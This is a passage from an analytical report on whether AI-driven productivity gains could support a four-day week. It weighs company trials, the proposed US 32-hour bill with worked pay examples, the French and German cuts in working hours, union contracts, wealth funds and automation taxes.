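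Novelty could affect results over six months, so the researchers surveyed staff again after a year. Most of the benefits had lasted, though job satisfaction had fallen back slightly. That follow-up covers only the organisations that kept the shorter week, over 90% of the total. In Britain, a survey of staff from 47 of the 61 organisations also found that the benefits had lasted a year. All the managers Autonomy's researchers consulted were positive too, but only 28 organisations took part in that part of the follow-up.

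Some of the evaluators also have an interest in the result. Autonomy helped organise the British pilot and runs trials as a consultancy, including 17 in 2023, according to its report *The UK's four-day week pilot one year on*. The university researchers, however, surveyed staff directly and did not share individual answers with employers.

Random assignment would settle many of these doubts. Fan and colleagues accept that their results probably overstate the average effect, because the companies chose to take part. They say that very few employers would let chance decide whether their staff get a day off. Fan suggests that governments could offer tax credits to companies that agree to random assignment, or that a large employer could introduce the shorter week in some teams before others.

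Despite these weaknesses, it is fairly safe to say that many small office-based companies can cut hours by about 10% at full pay and that their staff feel better for it. The trials provide much less support for a 20% cut, or for a law that would apply to hospitals and shops as well as to companies that volunteer.

### Companies that credit AI

The British pilot ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Most of the six-country trials were also early, since the version the journal rejected in March 2024 already covered 123 companies. Many employees at these companies may have tried a chatbot, but coding agents did not yet exist in their current form. None of these trials seems to have recorded how much employees used AI.

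Convictional, Roger Kirkness's software startup, is the clearest case of a company that shortened its working week because of AI. Since June 2025, its staff have worked nine to five, Monday to Thursday, and taken turns being on call on Fridays. One of its engineers told Axios he was amazed at how much faster he could work.

Kirkness gave reasons on the Convictional website besides wanting rested, creative staff. New AI models could do so much of what he had considered work that he wanted to share the benefit with his staff. He also thought a shorter week would build the trust people needed to adopt AI faster. He had read Schor's book on the four-day week before deciding. His stated goal was to maximise productivity, and he expected output to rise.

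He called the change permanent, but Convictional's written policy, *Four Day Workweek* (2025), makes the four-day week depend on productivity. It allowed the company to change pay or hours in January 2026 if the experiment failed, and the company still expects extra hours when deadlines require them. Neither document reports how much time AI had saved or compares output before and after the change.

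Slashdot's *Could AI Bring Us Four-Day Workweeks?* (2026) excerpts a *Washington Post* report in which other companies say AI saves them enough time to start or keep a four-day week. One of them, Peak PEO in London, helps businesses employ people abroad. Its chief executive said that job openings that used to attract two applicants attracted 350 after the company shortened its week. That is a strong reason to offer a shorter week, whether or not a company uses AI.

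A survey of more than 1,000 American business leaders found that 29% of companies with a four-day week used AI extensively, compared with 8% of those with a five-day week, according to Tech Newsday's *Companies experiment with four day work week enabled by AI* (2024). AI may have helped the first group cut their hours, or adventurous managers may be more likely to try both. The other 71% of four-day companies did not use AI extensively. Prakash reports that Earthly, a climate technology company in London, had a four-day week well before ChatGPT came out.

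### What AI could add

These firms found the time by changing their meetings and habits, so firms like them can cut four or five hours from the week without AI. A company that brings in AI and reorganises its work in the same month cannot easily tell which of the two made the shorter week possible.

AI could still help companies shorten the week further. Staff in the British pilot averaged 34 hours a week, two more than the 32 hours of a full four-day week. American users of generative AI said in late 2024 that it saved them 5.4% of their working time. Even that modest saving could cut 34 hours to about 32 hours and 10 minutes. The two savings may not add up, though, because companies may have already cut some of the work that AI would speed up, such as meetings it would summarize.

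In the trials, employers promised the day off first, which gave staff a strong reason to look for time to save. Most companies that adopt AI introduce the tool first, and the Danish survey suggests that other tasks then fill most of the time saved. This difference in order may matter more than the tool itself. Better tools make a four-day week easier to maintain, but employers still have to commit to one.

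To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare companies that have both new AI tools and a shorter week with companies that have only the tools, only the shorter week, or neither. The pilots OpenAI proposes would test whether output holds up, but without these comparison groups they could not show how much of the result was due to AI.

Four4All, a new European project led by the University of Salford, will have data on about 390 firms and 12,000 workers, according to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?*. Its researchers plan to study failed experiments as well as employers that have kept a shorter week for years, which should help correct for earlier studies' reliance on successful volunteers. The announced plans mention AI only as a tool for conducting one of the surveys.

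## Laws and agreements that turn productivity into shorter hours or higher pay

The employers in the four-day-week trials volunteered. A law or a union contract can also bind employers who would rather use the time saved to produce more. But each covers only some workers, and employers can respond by paying overtime, hiring new people at lower pay or buying more software.

### The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act

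The bill that Sanders and Takano reintroduced in September 2026 would make long weeks more expensive without banning them, like the 1938 Act it amends. Sataua reports that the overtime threshold would start to fall at least six months after the bill became law. The U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, the version Sanders introduced in 2024, sets the threshold at 38 hours in the first year, 36 in the second, 34 in the third and 32 from then on. That timetable reaches 32 hours about three and a half years after enactment, while Sataua gives four years for the new version.

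Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. Federal law now requires no daily overtime, so a nurse on $30 an hour who works three 12-hour shifts earns $1,080. Under the bill, 12 of those 36 hours would count as overtime and she would earn $1,260. The daily rule would make it expensive to fit 32 hours into three long days. But employers could spread those hours over five days of six hours and 24 minutes without paying overtime, so the bill would not guarantee a four-day week.

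The 2024 text also forbids employers to cut an employee's total weekly pay, regular rate or benefits because of the new threshold.

The House sent the bill to its Committee on Education and Workforce on the day Takano introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *HR 10323* (2026) lists no votes since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will very probably have to introduce it again.

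### One designer's pay under the bill

If the designer on $30 an hour is an hourly employee with a right to overtime, her employer can either keep her for 40 hours and pay the overtime, or send her home when she reaches the overtime threshold and still pay her old weekly wage of $1,200.

| Overtime threshold | Weekly pay if she works 40 hours | Hourly pay if she stops at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
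| 40 hours (now) | $1,200 | $30.00 |
| 38 hours | $1,230 | $31.58 |
| 36 hours | $1,260 | $33.33 |
| 34 hours | $1,290 | $35.29 |
| 32 hours | $1,320 | $37.50 |

Once the threshold reaches 32 hours, the employer owes her $1,200 for four days of work and $1,320 for five. The fifth day costs him only $120, and she brings in $400 that day, or $500 with the image tool, so an employer with enough work would keep her for all five days. The bill would probably give her a 10% raise but no extra free time.

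The outcome changes if her employer first moves her to 32 hours and later wants her back on Fridays. Her regular rate is then $37.50, so a Friday at time and a half costs $450. She would bring in more than that only with the image tool, so a better tool can make employers more willing to pay for a fifth day.

The ban on pay cuts protects only people who already have a job, so an employer could offer a new designer about $27.27 an hour. With eight hours of overtime, she would earn $1,200 for 40 hours, the same as the job paid before the law. Competition for staff might prevent this, and a minimum wage would prevent it for the lowest-paid jobs. Where neither does, weekly hours and pay would eventually be about the same as before the law.

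### Whom the bill would miss

The bill applies only to nonexempt employees, who have a right to overtime under federal law. Most programmers do not have that right. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #17E* (2024) lists systems analysts, programmers and software engineers among the employees whom an employer can exempt if their duties and pay meet certain tests. According to the department, the pay test requires at least $684 a week in salary or $27.63 an hour. The median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, almost four times the salary minimum. A separate exemption covers many office workers who earn $107,432 or more a year. The 2024 text of the bill does not change any of these exemptions.

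An employer can exempt a salaried designer from overtime pay if her work depends mainly on originality or talent. Using software does not make her exempt as a computer employee.

A second bill from Sanders and Takano would extend overtime pay to some of these people. Only 8% of full-time salaried workers now qualify for overtime on the basis of their salary alone, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Takano Introduce Legislation to Expand Overtime Pay*. The bill would raise the salary limit for overtime to $45,000 in 2026 and then in steps to $75,000 in 2029. From 2030, it would cover 55% of full-time salaried workers, with a limit of perhaps $98,000. The median graphic designer, who earns $62,960, would gain a right to overtime when the limit reached $65,000 in 2028, but the median developer still would not.

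Freelancers who work as independent contractors have no right to overtime or a minimum wage, according to National Law Review. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* reports that 58% of people in a group that includes illustrators are self-employed, and the bureau expects competition from AI to reduce illustrators' jobs. Under a rule that the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced in November, officials will decide who is a contractor mainly by who controls the work and whether the worker can make a profit or loss through her own initiative or investment. An illustrator who sets her prices and chooses her clients would very probably count as a contractor. If a studio tells her when and how to work, she may be an employee even if her contract says otherwise, because actual practice counts for more.

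Most of the people the bill does cover have other kinds of jobs. Takano's office, in an earlier summary titled *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, describes them as typically hourly workers in industries such as hospitality, transport, construction, manufacturing and retail. Coding and image tools have done little to raise a waiter's output per hour. The bill would therefore mainly help people whose employers have gained the least from these tools, with little direct benefit to the people who use them.

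Supporters can fairly answer that waiters have as good a claim to free time as programmers, and that a 32-hour standard might also spread to exempt staff by custom, as the 40-hour week did. But the restaurant would still have to find the money to cover its higher labor costs.

### What happened when France cut the week

France has cut its legal working week twice in recent decades, first in February 1982, when a new socialist government reduced it from 40 hours to 39. Employers had to keep the monthly pay of their existing minimum-wage staff unchanged, and most did the same for everyone else. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, Crépon and Kramarz (2000) compared people who had worked 40 hours in March 1981 with similar people who already worked 36 to 39. They estimate that 2–4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change.

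Minimum-wage workers suffered most, with extra job losses of around 8%. The guarantee covered only existing staff, so a new recruit on the minimum wage cost about 100 francs a month less than a colleague doing the same work. Some employers seem to have replaced existing staff with cheaper recruits. Allowing for such replacements, Crépon and Kramarz put the net loss of low-wage jobs at roughly 2% a year. The American ban on pay cuts would create the same gap between existing and new staff, with a much larger cut in hours.

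The government had also raised the minimum wage by 5% in July 1981, and the one-hour cut in the working week accounts for only about a third of the 7.5% rise in the hourly cost of minimum-wage workers over that year. Some employers kept the 40-hour week, and about a fifth of the workforce received overtime pay for the fortieth hour.

The second cut, from 39 hours to 35, was four times as large. It applied to firms with 20 or more employees from 2000 and to smaller firms from 2002. Firms had to keep weekly pay the same, which meant raising hourly pay by 11.4%. The government reduced payroll taxes on low-wage jobs to help employers that adopted the 35-hour week.

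Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, compared firms with 22 to 48 employees, which had to switch to the shorter week in 2000, with firms of 10 to 18, which could wait. To separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax cuts, they also used differences in how many full-time and low-paid staff each firm employed. The table gives their estimates for the larger firms relative to the smaller ones. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms.

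| | Shorter week with tax cuts | Shorter week alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | no change | −4% |
| Total hours | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added | −1% | −1.6% |

Value added fell much less than hours, so output per hour rose by about 5%. Part of that increase came from firms employing more managers and professionals and fewer lower-skilled staff. After allowing for this and for other effects of working fewer hours, Carry and colleagues attribute a gain of about 2% to higher productivity. Like the companies in the British pilot, French firms found some savings, but these were far too small to cover an 11.4% rise in hourly pay.

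The averages in the table understate the effect on firms that had to switch. Many small firms adopted the 35-hour week early to claim the tax cut, and some larger firms were late, so the law changed the behaviour of only about a third of the larger firms. At those firms, the shorter week alone would have reduced jobs by around 11%. They had turned down the subsidy until the law forced them to switch, so a shorter week may have suited them least.

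An earlier French study, *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy* (Chemin and Wasmer, 2009), found no effect of the 35-hour week on jobs. Alsace-Moselle has two extra public holidays, a relic of German rule, and employers there counted them towards the reduction in hours. The reduction was therefore about 10% smaller than elsewhere, yet employment followed the same path as in the rest of France. But with such a small difference in hours, even if the 35-hour week had created or destroyed 4% of jobs, employment in Alsace-Moselle would have differed from its neighbours by only about 0.4%, which is hard to detect in one region. Carry and colleagues studied a much larger difference in hours, so their result deserves more weight.

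### Germany's negotiated cuts

From 1985, German metalworkers' and printers' unions negotiated reductions from a 40-hour week, and other industries followed. Hunt's *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked* finds that, unlike some French firms, German employers seldom kept everyone at the same hours and paid more overtime. In manufacturing, people worked 0.85 to 1 hour less for each hour that the agreements removed.

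Hunt found that for every hour cut from the working week, hourly pay rose by 2–3% relative to other industries, enough to keep workers' monthly earnings level with those in other industries. The unions' main aim was to create jobs, but *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt, 1999) concludes that the shorter week may have reduced employment between 1984 and 1994. If it did, output probably fell too, though these studies did not measure it.

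For workers who kept their jobs, the German agreements achieved most of what supporters of a four-day week want. They cut hours gradually and across whole industries, so an employer who shortened the week did not have to worry about German rivals keeping longer hours.

### The lump of labour

French governments and German unions expected shorter hours to create jobs. Economists often object that this assumes the amount of work in an economy is fixed, a mistake they call the lump-of-labour fallacy. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of longer working hours* describes the policy as splitting a fixed number of hours among more workers.

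A studio with ten illustrators has 400 hours of work a week. If everyone moved to 32 hours and the amount of work stayed fixed, the owner would need two or three more people. But if he kept weekly pay the same, each hour would cost him 25% more. He might then raise prices and lose customers, or buy software instead of hiring, and either would leave him needing fewer than 400 hours.

The evidence supports the objection. If the total hours of work had been fixed, France's 35-hour week would have raised employment by 11.4% at firms that switched. Instead, employment stayed level with the help of a subsidy and would have fallen without it. But *Working Time Reduction, Employment, and Productivity*, an earlier version of Carry and colleagues' paper, reports that firms made up for the shorter hours of higher-skilled staff by employing more of them. Lower-skilled workers, who needed work-sharing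 more, lost both hours and jobs.

These studies also test something different from what Schor proposes for AI. In France and Germany, employers had to find extra productivity after hours fell. If an image tool has already made the studio 25% more productive and customers want no more illustrations than before, a four-day week would save two existing jobs without raising the cost of an illustration. The lump-of-labour objection is weaker in that case, but it applies again if a lower price would bring in more customers.

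### Whether employers could afford it

The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel executives at large American companies, told a Senate committee that it opposes a law that would lower the overtime threshold and forbid pay cuts. It does not oppose a 32-hour week where that makes sense for the employer. It argued that under such a law hospitals and hotels would have to hire more people or pay overtime to stay open, when many employers already struggle to fill jobs, and that warehouse staff can move only so many products an hour.

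The timetable is the strongest part of this case. For productivity gains alone to make up for the hours lost in moving to a 32-hour week, output per hour would have to rise by 25% in about three and a half years, or 6.6% a year. At the 2.5% a year that Furman expects, it would rise by 9% over that period, enough for a week of about 36 hours and 40 minutes. The rest would have to come from lower profits, higher prices or lost jobs.

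Sanders and Takano would reply that workers are also owed for past growth. A 32-hour week at full pay raises hourly pay by 25%, slightly less than the 30% by which typical pay has fallen behind the postwar pattern. This is a reasonable argument about fairness, but today's employers may not have the money from that growth. Part of it went to highly paid staff and to shareholders who have since sold their shares, and a restaurant that opened last year never received any.

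The American bill would cut the week by a fifth, more than any of the 11 national reductions in other countries since 1983 that Carry and colleagues list. Those reductions all kept pay the same, and they include Chile's from 45 hours to 40 and Mexico's, in 2026, from 48 to 40. The largest cut the week by a sixth, and none went below 35 hours.

Higher hourly pay also gives employers more reason to automate, and foreign competitors would not face the same rule. A client who finds a studio's prices too high can commission a logo from Bangladesh for two dollars. French firms lost only 1% of their value added, which suggests that fears about competitiveness can be exaggerated. However, those firms received a subsidy and had a smaller cut in hours.

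A similar subsidy would be expensive in the United States. France's tax cuts offset about 60% of the rise in hourly pay. Offsetting the same share of the designer's extra $7.50 an hour would cost $144 a week, or about $7,500 a year. In France, the tax cuts cost 63% of a year's gross pay for each job they saved, before counting any savings on unemployment benefits.

### Bargaining over AI

A union contract can cover salaried developers who are exempt from overtime law, and its terms can be tailored to one workplace. Kickstarter's staff went on strike in 2025, partly to protect their four-day week. Their contract requires full output, which protects the company, but this clause doesn't give staff more time off if AI later lets them do a week's work in three days.

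Other recent agreements cover AI but don't share the savings from it with workers. Video-game testers at Microsoft's ZeniMax studios ratified a contract in 2025 that raised pay by 13.5%, regardless of any increase in output, and set rules for the company's use of AI. Video-game performers won the right to refuse a company's use of their digital replicas. Such terms can protect jobs and bargaining power, but no well-known American agreement yet gives workers a fixed share of measured gains from AI.

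One reason may be that the gain is hard to measure. Suppose a union of Microsoft engineers had agreed in January 2026 that half of any rise in merged pull requests would go to shorter hours. The 24% increase would have reduced a 40-hour week to about 35 hours and 40 minutes. But engineers would have had a reason to split their work into smaller requests, and managers would have had a reason to dispute the figures. A contract that promised the time off first, as employers did in the trials, would avoid these disputes.

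The bigger limitation is how few American workers union agreements cover. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the US now belong to a union. In France, according to Crépon and Kramarz, collective agreements covered about 95% of jobs, though far fewer workers were union members, because agreements there extend to non-members. If an American union wins a shorter week at one studio, competitors outside the agreement can undercut that studio.

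Freelancers also face a legal obstacle. American competition law generally treats the self-employed as businesses, so illustrators who agreed on a minimum price could face a price-fixing case. Sajjad Hossain's circle of designers in Bangladesh had an unwritten minimum price, but it collapsed.

### Wealth funds and taxes

OpenAI's policy paper proposes benefit bonuses, through which employers would pass on part of an efficiency gain as better benefits. Developers who are exempt from overtime pay could benefit, for example through larger pension contributions. But the bonuses depend on employers' willingness to share the gains, and they don't help freelancers or graduates who haven't been hired.

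A public wealth fund could reach all of them. The government would own shares in companies, including those that profit from AI, and pay part of the return to every citizen. Alaska has done something similar with oil money since 1982. Its 2025 dividend was $1,000 per resident, enough to replace about four days of the designer's pay.

Replacing her pay for every Friday would cost $12,480 a year. If the fund paid out 4% of its value annually, it would need $312,000 for each worker, or about $47 trillion for 150 million Americans, roughly one and a half times the country's annual output. Today's share prices already include the AI profits that investors expect, so a fund that bought shares at those prices would gain only if the companies did better than expected. Companies could give the fund shares instead, at their existing owners' expense.

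A fund that size would leave the designer much better off, but it might not shorten her week much. Swedish lottery winners earned 10 cents less for each extra dollar they received. If she responded to $12,480 a year in the same way, and her employer let her, she would work about 48 minutes less a week.

Taxes on capital could pay for such a fund, or for a French-style subsidy. A tax on profits would raise money without changing which option is more profitable for an employer. In the studio, the owner has $8,000 left after payroll with a four-day week and $10,400 if he dismisses two people. Even if a 50% tax applied to the whole remainder, he would keep $4,000 or $5,200 and still prefer to dismiss them. Any benefit to workers therefore depends on how the government spends the revenue. If the tax is high enough, the owner may also invest less in tools that would have made his staff more productive.

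A tax on automated labour would be meant to encourage employers to shorten the week instead of dismissing staff. To make the four-day week as profitable as dismissing two illustrators, it would have to take the full $2,400 a week that the owner saves by dismissing them. Officials would also have to decide which jobs AI had replaced, which would be hard because most employers shrink by not filling vacancies, leaving no dismissal to tax. A tax on each use of an AI tool would be easier to collect, but it would apply equally to an owner who dismisses two people and a freelancer who uses the tool to work a four-day week.

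There are still two good arguments for taxing automation, though neither justifies a tax of $2,400. American employers pay 7.65% in payroll taxes on most wages, or about $92 a week for the designer, but no such tax on software that does her work. A modest tax on automation, or a lower one on wages, would reduce this incentive to replace workers with software. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that firms cut too many jobs because other firms bear part of the loss. If that is right, a tax equal to the part other firms bear would make firms take it into account.

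OpenAI has so far done little beyond publishing its ideas. By June 2026 it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000, according to its web page. A national wealth fund, a tax on automation and the 32-hour bill would all require Congress to pass legislation.
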